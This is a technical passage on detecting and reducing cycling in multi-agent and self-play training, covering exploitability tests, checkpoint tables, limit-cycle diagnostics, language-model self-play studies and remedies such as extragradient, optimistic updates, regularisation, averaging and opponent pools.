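A table contains only saved opponents. Training a new opponent against a frozen checkpoint can reveal weaknesses that none of them exploits. The checkpoint doesn't react, so this is ordinary training in a fixed environment. The new opponent's average winnings above the value of the game are an estimate of the checkpoint's exploitability.

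Apart from sampling error, this estimate is a lower bound on exploitability, because no trained opponent can do better than a best response. For example, the rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock half the time has an exploitability of ¼. If the new opponent learns to play paper only 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, it wins an average of 0.6 · ¼ − 0.2 · ¼ = 0.10 per round, which is less than half the player's true exploitability.

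A large win by the new opponent proves that a weakness exists, but a failure to win may only mean that the opponent's training was too short or got stuck. Training several opponents from different starting points reduces this risk. The final score should come from new games, because selecting the opponent with the best score favors lucky results and can push the estimate above the true value.

In games with two different roles, A and B, the value of the game is often unknown. Training a new opponent against each frozen player avoids the need to know it. The new A's payoff against the frozen B plus the new B's payoff against the frozen A is a lower bound on the duality gap, because the value cancels out in the sum.

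Such tests matter even for players with good averages. One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's Generalist predators was effective against most prey, but one prey's back-and-forth movement made it spin harmlessly on the spot. This weakness barely lowers an average over 40 opponents, but an opponent trained against the predator might find it quickly.

Playing the fresh opponent against checkpoints from the rest of the run can reveal a cycle. If the opponent beats the checkpoint it trained against, loses to later ones, and then beats still later ones, the old weakness has come back.

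### What it costs, and how to sample

With g checkpoints per side, a full table needs g² pairings, so doubling the number of checkpoints quadruples the work. Testing each checkpoint against only its current and past opponents needs about half as many pairings. Near an even match, 100 games per pairing give a standard error of 5 percentage points in the win rate, and halving that error takes 400 games.

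Miconi and Channon use only every tenth generation, which reduces the table for 500 generations from 250,000 pairings to 2,500. This can also make the table easier to read, because it removes short-term fluctuations.

Sampling can hide a cycle, though. In the second made-up table, keeping only checkpoints 1, 3 and 5 leaves only 50s. It is safer to sample the whole run thinly and then test a few shorter stretches with every available checkpoint. Spacing the samples unevenly also makes them less likely to all fall at the same points of the cycle.

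Bader-Natal and Pollack describe another way to reduce the number of pairings, by comparing only checkpoints within a moving window. For a run of g generations, a window of b generations needs 2bg − b² pairings, or 47,500 when b is 50 and g is 500. But a window shorter than one full cycle can't show that an earlier strategy has returned.

They also warn against saving only the best member of each generation when training involves whole populations, because the results then depend on how one defines "best" and provide little information about the other members. With 100 members per population, playing all members against all others requires 10,000 pairings for every entry in the table, so a random sample of members may be the only practical choice.

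Testing across independent runs requires more pairings. Miconi estimates that N runs with k sampled champions each require about (kN)²/2. He found that two runs were enough to expose champions that looked strong only against opponents from their own run.

If even a sampled table takes too much compute, a good substitute is to play every checkpoint against a few fixed opponents from different stages of training. With five opponents, this takes only 5g pairings and fills in five columns of the table. In the second made-up table, the first column alone shows the rise, fall and return.

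### When there is no opponent to replay

The method is easy to apply to reward models and discriminators, which developers can save and rerun on old and new outputs. It is harder to apply to users. A company can keep old versions of its model and the data from each period, then score every version on every period's data, but those data record only how people reacted to the version in use at the time.

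With k = 1, the forecasts of the traffic app from the previous section alternated between 30 and 10 minutes, while the trips took 10 and then 30. A version that forecasts 30 minutes is off by 20 on the data from its own period and exactly right on the data from the next. Across the whole table, the errors alternate between 20 and 0, which makes the cycle easy to see. But the zeros are misleading, because if the company had used the 30-minute forecast in that next period, drivers would have avoided the road again, the trip would have taken 10 minutes, and the error would have been 20.

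Recommender data have a further gap, because they contain no reactions to items that nobody was shown. A platform can partly fill it by giving a small random group of today's users an old version of the recommender. The platform can then test old models on current users, but not the current model on last year's users. Creators would also keep adapting to the version that most people see.

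## Telling a cycle from slow convergence in a single run

A table of checkpoints can show that old strategies came back, but not whether they will keep coming back, because a run that spirals slowly towards a fixed point also revisits old strategies. To tell a persistent cycle from slow convergence, a developer has to measure how the swings change over time, and often has to experiment on the run.

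In games small enough to write down, the payoff table can indicate before training whether learning is likely to converge. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) generated random two-player payoff tables and looked for loops in which each player keeps switching to the best response to the other's last move. These loops predicted that six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge, and they became more common as games got more complicated and more competitive. Nobody has the payoff table for a large network, so the evidence has to come from the training run.

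### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Size of the swings | Return to earlier states | After freezing the environment | With smaller steps | After restarts inside and outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit cycle | Constant | Once per lap | Swings stop | Same loop, or a smaller one if the steps caused it | Both runs go back to the loop |
| Neighbouring loops, as in the xy example | Constant, apart from step errors | Once per lap | Swings stop | Same loop, with less outward creep | Each run stays on its new loop |
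| Decaying spiral | Shrinks | Near misses, ever closer to the centre | Swings stop | Still shrinks | Both runs spiral inwards |
| Slow convergence without rotation | No swings | None | Learner settles | Same path in more steps | Both runs approach without circling |
| Noise around a fixed point | Irregular, with a steady average | By chance, or roughly once per lap if the noise sustains a spiral | Jitter continues | Jitter shrinks | Both runs fall back to the usual jitter |
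| Drift | No swings | None | Stops if the environment drove it | Same path in more steps | Both runs keep moving the same way |
| Outside change | Follows the outside cause | If the cause repeats | Swings continue | Same timing by the calendar | Both runs fall back in step with the cause |

No single column of the table distinguishes all the rows. For example, freezing the environment stops both a limit cycle and a decaying spiral, so that test can't be used to distinguish between them.

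### Measuring whether the swings shrink

The most direct passive test is to record the height of each swing, take logarithms and fit a straight line against the number of laps. The slope is the decay per lap. If each height has a relative error e and the errors are independent, the slope from N peaks has a standard error of

e · √(12/(N³ − N))

The next table shows how many full turns are needed to reduce this error to a third of the true decay. At that point the fit has about an 85 percent chance of excluding zero decay.

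| True decay per lap | Turns needed with 10% error in each height | Turns needed with 3% error |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 3 |
| 1% | 22 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 102 | 45 |

Recording more turns of the cycle helps much more than saving more checkpoints per turn. Doubling the length of the record cuts the variance of the slope by a factor of about eight, while doubling the number of readings over the same length only halves it. *Reshaped Three-Body Interactions and the Observation of an Efimov State* (2023) derives the same scaling for the frequency of a steady oscillation, using a weak signal in a physics experiment. Decay is harder to measure than frequency. Hernandez, in *Topics in Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 5*, notes that noisy vibration signals contain much less information about damping than about frequency. A developer may therefore know quite precisely how long each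 turn takes and still be unable to tell whether the swings are dying out.

Engineers often use just two peaks and divide the logarithm of their height ratio by the number of laps between them. *Optimizing logarithmic decrement damping estimation through uncertainty propagation* (Little and Mann, 2019) shows that the best second peak is always the same fraction of the first peak's height. That fraction is about one third if both heights have the same absolute error. Swings that lose 6 percent per lap take 18 laps to shrink that far, and swings that lose 1 percent take about 110.

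A record can also be too long, because readings taken after the swings have died away are mostly noise. *Rapid parameter estimation of discrete decaying signals using autoencoder networks* (2021) includes a correction for these readings. Random shocks to the system differ from reading errors because their effects carry over from one lap to the next. For a pressure sensor with both kinds of noise, *Fast, optimal readout of a tethered optomechanical pressure sensor* (2026) finds that the best recording time is much shorter than the one used in earlier experiments.

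The fit assumes that the swings lose a constant fraction per lap. Some runs instead converge by a power law, as fictitious play does, and the gap then falls along a straight line on log-log axes. A line that gradually flattens suggests that the gap is levelling off above zero. Suppose one gap is exactly 1/√t and another is 0.005 higher throughout. Between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, their slopes are −0.50 and −0.39, which might be hard to distinguish in a noisy record. Between rounds 10,000 and 100,000, the second slope flattens to −0.26. If the gap oscillates, the readings should come from the same point in each lap. Some of the fictitious-play games described earlier converge too slowly for even a perfect log-log plot to reveal it in any practical run.

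If a run switches between distinct behaviours, the length of each stretch of one behaviour provides another test. If these stretches keep taking up a constant share of elapsed time, as in Shapley's game, the time average isn't settling. This test gathers data slowly. When each stretch is 6.5 times as long as the one before, extending training from 1,000 rounds to a million adds fewer than four stretches.

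### Looking for returns

A *recurrence plot* is a square grid with the checkpoints in order along both axes. A cell is dark if its two checkpoints are similar. A steady cycle produces dark lines parallel to the main diagonal, spaced one cycle apart. Drift produces only a dark band along the diagonal. A decaying spiral produces lines that merge into a dark block, because the late checkpoints are all close to the fixed point and so to one another.

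A network can return to an old behaviour without returning to its old parameters, so comparing parameters can miss a cycle. Suppose the behaviour follows a circle of radius 1 while random changes in parameters that don't affect it add up to a distance of 3 per lap. The total distance from the start is typically about 2.9 after half a lap and 3.0 after a full lap, so it doesn't reveal that the behaviour has returned to where it began. Comparing the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs avoids this problem.

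Plots of only two quantities need care too, because a true cycle can cross itself in such a plot. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) describes an exception, in which players with two moves each are arranged in a ring and each player's payoff depends only on its own move and that of the player before it. In a plot of two neighbouring players' strategies, a limit cycle of this system is always a closed curve that never crosses itself.

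*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a curve and a copy of itself shifted in time. If the curve oscillates, the autocorrelation peaks again at a shift of one lap. A *power spectrum*, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, also reveals oscillations but needs more data. In predator-prey simulations, Pineda-Krch, Blok and colleagues (*A tale of two cycles*, 2007) needed at least 25 laps to detect oscillations reliably with power spectra. Their spectra also couldn't separate limit cycles from oscillations that noise keeps going. The path-angle and the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian can confirm that a system rotates, but a system that slowly spirals in to a fixed point rotates too.

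### Random motion that looks like an orbit

Researchers often plot a training run along its *principal components*, the few directions in which the parameters varied most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) prove in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a purely random walk in many dimensions produces smooth curves in such a plot. The first component follows half a cosine wave over the whole walk, the second a full wave, and the third one and a half waves. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, and plotting the second against the third gives a curve with a loop in it.

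The first two components also account for about 61 and 15 percent of the variation, which can make them look meaningful. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the pattern with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and its path closely resembled a random walk with drift.

The simplest check is to record the run for longer and see whether the period changes. Doubling the record doubles the period of the waves that a random walk produces in the principal components, while a real cycle keeps its period. A circular orbit also produces two components with the same period and about the same share of the variation, a quarter of a cycle out of phase.

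Noise around a fixed point can also mislead. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that in very many dimensions, the noise pushes the run outwards until the pull of the fixed point balances it. The run then wanders over a sphere at a nearly constant distance from the fixed point. That distance suggests a loop, but a recurrence plot would show no regular returns.

The hardest false positive is a damped system that noise keeps kicking. Without noise it would spiral in and stop. With noise, it oscillates forever at a fairly regular period, although it has no limit cycle. Ecologists call this a *quasi-cycle*. Pineda-Krch and colleagues propose two tests for it:

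- **Autocorrelation after one lap.** In their simulations, its swings had shrunk to well below 0.05 for quasi-cycles and stayed above 0.05 for limit cycles.
- **Distribution of states.** Quasi-cycles give a bell-shaped distribution centred on the fixed point. Limit cycles give one shaped like the rim of a crater, with a dip in the middle.

I would not use the 0.05 threshold for training runs. In a noisy linear spiral, the autocorrelation shrinks at the same rate as the spiral, so it falls below 0.05 after one lap only if the spiral loses more than 95 percent of its size per lap. The damped xy example loses 6 percent per lap, which leaves an autocorrelation of 0.94, so the threshold would misclassify it as a limit cycle. Pineda-Krch and colleagues caution that the threshold comes from a single model.

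A slowly fading autocorrelation doesn't prove that there is no limit cycle, either. *Stable limit cycles perturbed by noise* (Louca, 2015) shows that a system on a limit cycle returns to the loop after a shock pushes it off, but doesn't correct for shocks that push it forwards or backwards along the loop. The timing therefore drifts, and the autocorrelation fades even though the swings keep their height. With a loop of radius 1, a lap of 2π time units and random shocks of strength 0.1, the autocorrelation falls to 0.97 after one lap, the same as for a quasi-cycle with 3 percent damping per lap.

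The crater test is better in principle, because the height of a quasi-cycle varies widely over time while that of a limit cycle stays near a fixed value. But with damping of 3 percent per lap, the height of a quasi-cycle changes appreciably only over tens of laps, so both kinds of cycle can show nearly constant swings in a ten-lap record. Measuring a quasi-cycle's damping is slow too. The number of laps needed to get the error down to a third of the decay is about nine divided by the decay per lap, or 300 laps at 3 percent. *Chemical Integration of ODEs using Idealized Abstract Solutions* (2023) also reports that existing methods couldn't reliably detect limit cycles in noisy simulated data from systems that had them.

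Even a famous record can be hard to classify. Canadian fur counts of lynx and hare show a ten-year cycle. Nisbet and Gurney interpreted the lynx oscillations as a quasi-cycle in 1976, but Pineda-Krch and colleagues later used more than 170 years of lynx data to classify the cycle as a limit cycle.

An outside cause is easier to recognise if random shocks hit the system. *Distinguishing intrinsic limit cycles from forced oscillations in ecological time series* (Louca and Doebeli, 2014) presents a method based on the fact that shocks to a passively driven system don't change the timing of the outside cause. On simulated records with 200 points over 20 cycles, the method was right more than 80 percent of the time. With 25 points over five cycles, its accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. Users need to rule out quasi-cycles and chaos before applying it.

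### Experiments on the run

Developers can copy the system and change one thing, which ecologists usually can't do. The copy should include the optimiser's internal state, such as its momentum, because resetting that state can disturb the run by itself.

**Freezing the environment** shows whether the learner's circling depends on the environment's reactions. With the opponent fixed, the learner descends an ordinary loss and can't cycle if its steps are small. Any remaining swings come from noise, steps that are too large or an outside cause. The learner may still move a long way before it settles, so what matters is whether it stops circling. In the damped xy example, if y stays at 1, x heads for −100, far outside the original loop. It's worth freezing each side in turn.

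**Halving the step size** doubles the number of steps per lap of a loop that belongs to the underlying motion, but leaves its size unchanged. If the steps themselves create the loop, it gets smaller. Hofbauer's *Game Dynamics* gives examples with different scaling. In one model of players who imitate each other, the loop's radius is proportional to the square root of the step size h. In another learning rule for matching pennies, the radius is about 3πh/16, so halving the step size halves the radius.

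Runs with identical settings can cycle with different periods if their seeds give them different starting points. Hofbauer describes a population playing rock-paper-scissors in which a constant fraction h switches to the best response at each step. At h = 0.3, the population reaches a cycle of three, six or nine steps, depending on where it starts. Smaller values of h add longer cycles.

Noise complicates the step-size test, because the jitter of gradient descent around a fixed point also shrinks roughly like √h. Increasing the batch size distinguishes this jitter from a loop caused by the steps. Quadrupling the batch size halves the jitter but leaves the loop about the same size.

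A developer can test for a limit cycle by restarting training from one point inside the suspected loop and one outside it. If the loop is a limit cycle, both runs will move back towards it, and their direction is often clear well before they reach it. For a small loop in a large network, the developer can estimate the centre by averaging the parameters over one lap, then start one copy halfway between the loop and the centre and another the same distance outside the loop. The test only makes sense if the networks at those points still work.

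If a cycle comes from the interaction, runs with other seeds should show a similar height and period, apart from cases like Hofbauer's, but the peaks needn't line up. Peaks at the same training step in every run suggest a common cause, such as the learning-rate schedule or a fixed data order. With live data, pausing training for half a cycle also helps distinguish a self-generated cycle, which resumes where it stopped, from a seasonal one, which will have advanced during the pause.

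### A worked example

The Dirac-GAN with the non-saturating loss and simultaneous steps is a good test case because we already know that it has a limit cycle. Averaged over a lap, its distance r from the fixed point follows approximately

d(r²)/dt = (h/4) · r² − r⁴/8

The first term is the outward push from the steps, and the second is the inward pull from the game. Suppose a developer who doesn't know this sees the generator's parameter θ start at 1 and swing around 0, taking about 126 steps per lap. The table gives approximate swing heights for this run and some comparisons.

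| Laps | Original run, h = 0.1 | Restart from inside, h = 0.1 | Smaller steps, h = 0.025 | Infinitely small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The swings halve over the first five laps but typically shrink much more slowly over the next five, so the early drop doesn't show that the run is converging. If each reading is off by about 0.02, a line fitted to the heights from laps 5 to 10 typically gives a decay of 1.4 percent per lap, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. That is consistent with either a limit cycle or a spiral that loses 2 or 3 percent per lap.

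The developer now freezes the discriminator. The generator stops swinging and moves in one direction, so the swings occur only when both networks are training. This rules out an outside cause and ordinary jitter.

Cutting the step size to a quarter gives a final height of about 0.22, half the original, which fits the square-root rule. But reaching that height takes four times as many laps, and each lap has four times as many steps. A developer who stopped after five laps would have measured 0.37 and got the scaling wrong. Larger batches don't change the height, so noise doesn't explain it.

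When training is restarted from inside the suspected cycle, the swings grow from 0.20 to 0.45, which rules out a decaying spiral. The original run had already approached the same height from outside, so this is a limit cycle, and its size depends on the step size.

### What a finite record can support

Without the equation, even this conclusion applies only to the laps the developer observed. Czechowski and Piliouras define a system's long-run states as those it keeps coming close to at arbitrarily late times. No finite record extends that far, and any record of apparently steady swings could also come from a sufficiently slow decay.

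A developer can still put an upper limit on the decay rate. Suppose the original run continues from lap 20 to lap 60, with the same reading error and no visible trend. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.06 percent per lap, so decay faster than about 0.12 percent per lap is unlikely. At that rate, the swings would take nearly 600 laps, or about 75,000 steps, to halve. They would lose less than 5 percent of their height over the 5,000 steps the developer observed.

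The bound over those 5,000 steps is measured, but extending it to 75,000 steps assumes that the decay rate stays the same. Some systems violate this assumption, such as the games in which Sanders and colleagues saw long irregular motion suddenly collapse to a fixed point. A report is therefore most useful when it gives a quantity, a horizon and a bound, for example that the win rate against a fixed set of opponents changed by at most 3 points over the last 50,000 steps.

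### Diagnostics in recent language-model training

Recent work on language-model self-play uses parts of these tests, though usually for other purposes. In a common set-up, one model writes problems and another learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports "mode cycling" in R-Zero, a method of this kind. R-Zero's penalty for repetition within a batch kept falling, but new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds. Comparing questions across rounds is close to making a recurrence plot, and it revealed repetition that the training objective did not capture.

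It doesn't establish a cycle, however, because questions within the same round also became more alike, as they would if the question writer had settled on a few types of problem. In a cycle, new questions would resemble those from several rounds ago more than those from the last round. Li and colleagues could check for this by breaking the similarity down by the number of rounds between questions, although their runs of up to five rounds leave little time for a full cycle.

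Longer runs help distinguish a plateau from slow progress. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a theorem-proving model for 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier studies, and fitted curves to the cumulative solve rate. Their method passed the projected ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline in fewer than 80 rounds. But a cumulative rate counts every problem solved so far, so it can't fall when the model forgets how to solve one. Plotting the current checkpoint's solve rate on the same problems would show any forgetting.

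Whether a run appears to have converged can depend on which metric is plotted. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) varied how strictly a filter screened the generated tasks. As the filter loosened, the training metrics deteriorated at settings where validation accuracy remained stable. A steady validation score is therefore weak evidence that the interaction between learner and environment has settled. Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves convergence for the average over training, but acknowledges that developers use the last iterate.

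Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) came closest to a freezing test in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They compared ordinary self-play with a version that had no training updates for writing problems, and entropy fell more slowly without those updates. But the same network wrote and solved the problems, so training it to solve them could still change the ones it wrote. A true freeze would need a separate, fixed copy of the network to write the problems.

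## Changes to training that reduce cycling

A developer who has found a cycle can change the update rule, the objective, which version of the model to release, the opponents, or the timing of training. Many of these changes work by adding a pull towards the fixed point. The xy game is good for measuring that pull because it has none of its own. Its continuous motion circles the origin, and ordinary simultaneous steps move away from it.

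### Extragradient and optimistic steps

An *extragradient* step begins with a trial step to (x̃, ỹ). It then moves from the original point, using the gradients calculated at the trial point:

x̃ = x − hy, ỹ = y + hx

x′ = x − hỹ, y′ = y + hx̃

From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, an ordinary step ends at (1, 0.1), which is 1.005 from the origin. The extragradient step uses (1, 0.1) as a trial point and ends at (0.99, 0.1), which is 0.995 from the origin.

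An *optimistic* step replaces the trial with a guess. It assumes that the gradient will change over the next step as it did over the last one, so it uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

x′ = x − h(2y − y₋), y′ = y + h(2x − x₋)

Here x₋ and y₋ are the values one step earlier. The table shows the distance from the origin for runs that start at (1, 0) with h = 0.1.

| Steps | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient | Optimistic |
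|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | about 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 12 | about 1 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 145 | about 1 | 0.0069 | 0.0063 |

The two remedies do equally well per step, but extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step and the optimistic method needs only one.

Peng, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration*, explain the effect with a fact from physics. When an object moves in a circle, its velocity changes toward the centre, so the difference between two successive gradients points inward. Their method weights this difference separately from the gradient, and equal weights give the optimistic step. They prove that the method converges at a constant rate on games like xy if the two weights are nearly equal. Their GAN experiment used weights of 0.0005 and 0.5, so its good results don't follow from that theorem.

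How quickly extragradient and the optimistic method spiral inward depends heavily on the step size. At h = 0.01, both need about 13,900 steps, or 22 laps, to halve the distance to the equilibrium, so a run of a few thousand steps would still look like a steady cycle. Both also diverge in this game if the step size is too large, extragradient when h is above 1 and the optimistic method when h is above about 0.58.

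*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces the optimistic method to a 1980 paper by Popov. Popov proved that the last iterate converges in any *convex-concave* game, a zero-sum game where each player's loss is bowl-shaped or flat in that player's own parameters. The result requires a step size below 1/(3L), where L limits how fast the gradients can change. The proof tracks the squared distance to an equilibrium. An outdated gradient can increase this distance, but only in proportion to how far the players have just moved. With small enough steps, other terms outweigh the increase. The movements must then shrink to zero, and the players can stop moving only at an equilibrium.

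Orabona proved the same result in June 2026 for optimistic multiplicative weights, without assuming that the game has a single equilibrium. The proof was difficult because multiplicative weights can slow down when a move's probability is close to zero, even if no equilibrium is near. ChatGPT helped find the missing step, which shows that no move whose probability has vanished would be worth using.

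GAN losses aren't convex-concave, so these theorems don't apply to them. Berard and colleagues trained mostly with an extragradient method and still measured rotation around the points where training ended. These updates reduce the size of the oscillations but don't remove the rotation.

*Negative momentum* also damps cycles. Ordinary momentum adds part of the last step to the next one, which pushes the xy pair outwards. Gidel and colleagues subtract part of the last step, and prove that this makes such games converge if the players take turns. With a momentum of −0.5 and h = 0.1, the distance halves in about 470 steps, compared with 137 for optimistic steps. With simultaneous updates, the pair diverges whatever the momentum. Gidel and colleagues also point out that GAN developers had been lowering their momentum settings over the years.

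### Gradient penalties

*Consensus optimization* adds a penalty of ½‖v‖², where v is the game vector field, to every player's loss. In the xy game, this penalty is ½(x² + y²), so reducing it pulls (x, y) straight towards the origin. With a penalty weight of 1 and h = 0.1, the distance to the origin halves in seven steps.

Consensus optimization can converge to any point where the gradients vanish, including bad ones. For example, a single learner with the loss −½x² has its highest loss at x = 0. Ordinary gradient descent moves away from that point, but consensus optimization converges to it when the penalty weight is above 1. Consensus optimization also needs second derivatives, which Peng and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

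GAN developers more often penalise the discriminator's slope with respect to its input. In the Dirac-GAN, such a penalty of strength γ changes the discriminator's motion near the solution to dψ/dt = θ/2 − γψ. At γ = 0.1, the distance to the solution halves in about 1.1 laps, and at γ = 1 the circling stops. Too strong a penalty slows convergence. At γ = 10, halving the distance takes about twice as long as at γ = 0.1, because the penalty keeps the discriminator's slope close to zero and the generator therefore moves slowly. The penalty doesn't move the solution, since the slope there is already zero.

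### Unequal learning rates

Giving the players different learning rates doesn't help in the pure xy game, where simultaneous steps diverge at any pair of rates. It can help a lot when one player has some damping of its own. Suppose the second player's loss is −xy + 0.05y², so its best response is y = 10x. With both learning rates at 0.05, the distance to the equilibrium halves in about 550 steps. Raising the second player's rate to 5 cuts this to about five steps, because the second player stays close to its best response and the first player descends an almost fixed loss.

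Raising the first player's rate to 5 instead makes the run diverge, with the distance doubling every six steps. In GANs, the discriminator usually gets the higher rate, but without damping, a fast discriminator only makes the generator and discriminator rotate faster, as in the Dirac-GAN.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Developers can also change the objective, so that each player loses payoff for moving away from a reference strategy. The charge is usually τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds this pull to multiplicative weights:

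new probability ∝ (old probability × reference probability^(hτ) × exp(h · payoff))^(1/(1 + hτ))

This is ordinary multiplicative weights when τ = 0. If τ is positive and the steps are small enough, the last iterate converges in two-player zero-sum games, but to the equilibrium of the altered game.

The table shows the size of that shift in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock counts double. The reference is an even mix of the three moves.

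| Pull τ | Rock, paper, scissors (percent) | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, 50, 25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 27, 50, 23 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 37, 39, 24 | 0.133 |
| Unlimited | 33, 33, 33 | 0.333 |

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors would hide this cost, because its equilibrium is already the even mix.

A weak pull towards a fixed point shifts the equilibrium only slightly, but it may not stop the cycle. In the xy game with simultaneous steps of 0.1, the pull needs a strength of at least about 0.05 to overcome the outward push of the steps. With a pull strength of 0.1, the swings around the shifted equilibrium halve every 139 steps, the same rate as with extragradient.

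A slowly moving reference can remove the shift. Players train until they reach the altered equilibrium, make that the new reference, and train again. With τ = 0.1 in the game above, this lowers exploitability from 0.034 to about 0.005 after one repeat. With τ = 1, exploitability first rises from 0.133 to 0.157, because the references spiral towards the true equilibrium.

DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts at the board game Stratego, uses this approach. Zhang and colleagues describe its method, Regularized Nash Dynamics. The reference changes the rewards, and the players then learn in the altered game until they converge. Large networks only approximate that convergence, and changing the reference too early can undo the benefit. In the preference-training example, the even mix became unstable when the reference moved to the latest model every round.

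An entropy bonus rewards a policy for varying its choices, which pulls the policy towards an even mix, as in the PPO runs of Rudolph and colleagues. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026), a moderate bonus raised PPO's win rate against the strongest scripted player from 37.1 to 43.5 percent. Doubling the bonus gave 39.7 percent, as one would expect if the pull towards an even mix had started to outweigh the benefit. However, each setting had only one training run, and none of the tests measured cycling.

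### Averaging the output

With averaging, training stays the same, but the developer releases the average of the strategies played during training instead of the final ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap of the average strategies after T rounds is of order 1/√T for ordinary multiplicative weights and 1/T for the optimistic version (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*).

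These guarantees apply to average strategies, and averaging a network's weights can produce a different strategy. Suppose a player spends two thirds of training on almost pure rock, with scores of 10, 0 and 0 for the three moves, and one third on almost pure paper, with scores of 0, 10 and 0. Its average strategy plays rock 67 percent of the time. A network with the average scores plays rock 96 percent of the time, because the conversion from scores to probabilities isn't linear.

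Hidden layers can make the mismatch worse. A tiny network that computes a·b·input gives the same output with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

Weight averaging works best when the checkpoints are close together, because the output is then nearly linear in the weights between them. GAN developers therefore tend to use an *exponential moving average*, which counts recent checkpoints more heavily. Yasin Yazıcı and colleagues reported in 2018 that generators with averaged weights produced better images than those with the latest weights on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. BigGAN, a large image generator from the same year, also used averaged weights to produce its images.

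A moving average of the parameters has to cover several laps to cancel a cycle. A decay of 0.999 per step averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.1, that is about sixteen laps, and the average settles about 0.01 from the origin while the pair keeps circling at a distance of 1. If a lap took 60,000 steps, the average would circle at almost the same distance as the pair. In a run with mode hopping, averaging generators that produce different clusters may give one that produces none of them well.

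### Choosing opponents from the past

A *hall of fame* is a collection of past champions that stay available as opponents. Zhang and colleagues set out several rules for choosing among saved opponents:

- *Fictitious self-play* picks uniformly from all past versions, which approximates playing against their average strategy.
- *δ-uniform self-play* picks uniformly from a recent part of the history. At δ = 0 it uses the whole history, and at δ = 1 only the latest version.
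- *Prioritised fictitious self-play* picks each opponent in proportion to f(x), where x is the learner's win rate against it. Choosing f(x) = (1 − x)² favours hard opponents, and f(x) = x(1 − x) favours even matches.

The next table shows how often a learner with four past opponents would face each one.

| Win rate against the opponent | Uniform | Favours hard opponents | Favours even matches |
|---|---|---|---|
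| 95% | 25% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 26% |

Prioritised sampling counters cycling directly. If the learner forgets how to beat an old opponent, its measured win rate against that opponent falls, and it plays that opponent more often. But the measured win rate changes only when the two play, and under the rule that favours hard opponents, an opponent that the learner beats 95 percent of the time appears in only three games out of a thousand. A common safeguard is to choose some opponents at random.

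The *double oracle* method chooses a mix of opponents by computing an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. It then adds a best response to that mix and repeats. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, the method starts with rock, adds paper, and then adds scissors. The next equilibrium is an even mix of all three, which no move can beat. Ordinary self-play would go from scissors back to rock.

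*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) extend this to large games by training each best response with reinforcement learning. This takes a lot of compute, because each addition to the pool is a full training run and the new policy must play all the others. Exploitability can also stay flat for a long time while the pool grows. In rock-paper-scissors, it stays at 1 until the pool contains all three moves, then drops to 0. In a game whose equilibrium needs a thousand strategies, PSRO has to find all of them to reach it.

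*Leagues* train several agents together and may include exploiters, which are trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. AlphaStar used such a league. Exploiters can play strategies that would never appear among the main agent's own past versions.

### The evidence on pools

Several experiments described earlier favour pools, including those with Core War programs and with networks that played ten-round rock-paper-scissors.

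*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to play games such as sumo and boxing. The opponent was the latest saved version 60 to 80 percent of the time and a random older one otherwise. After 70,000 updates, the final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint tested. This is a weak test in games with many draws, since a policy that wins 10 percent, draws 45 percent and loses 45 percent would pass. The boxing result is stronger, with a win rate above 80 percent against every earlier checkpoint. The paper did not include a comparison with naive self-play, so playing older versions may not be the reason for these results.

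In Patwa's experiments with Big 2, a four-player card game, training against past versions of the policy did slightly worse than training only against the current one. With PPO, a policy trained only against its current self won 43.5 percent of games against three copies of the strongest scripted player (an equally strong player would win 25 percent). Training against saved checkpoints gave 40.6 percent, and training only against the scripted player gave 37.8 percent. Patwa suggests that training against older checkpoints used up a limited training budget on mistakes the policy no longer made.

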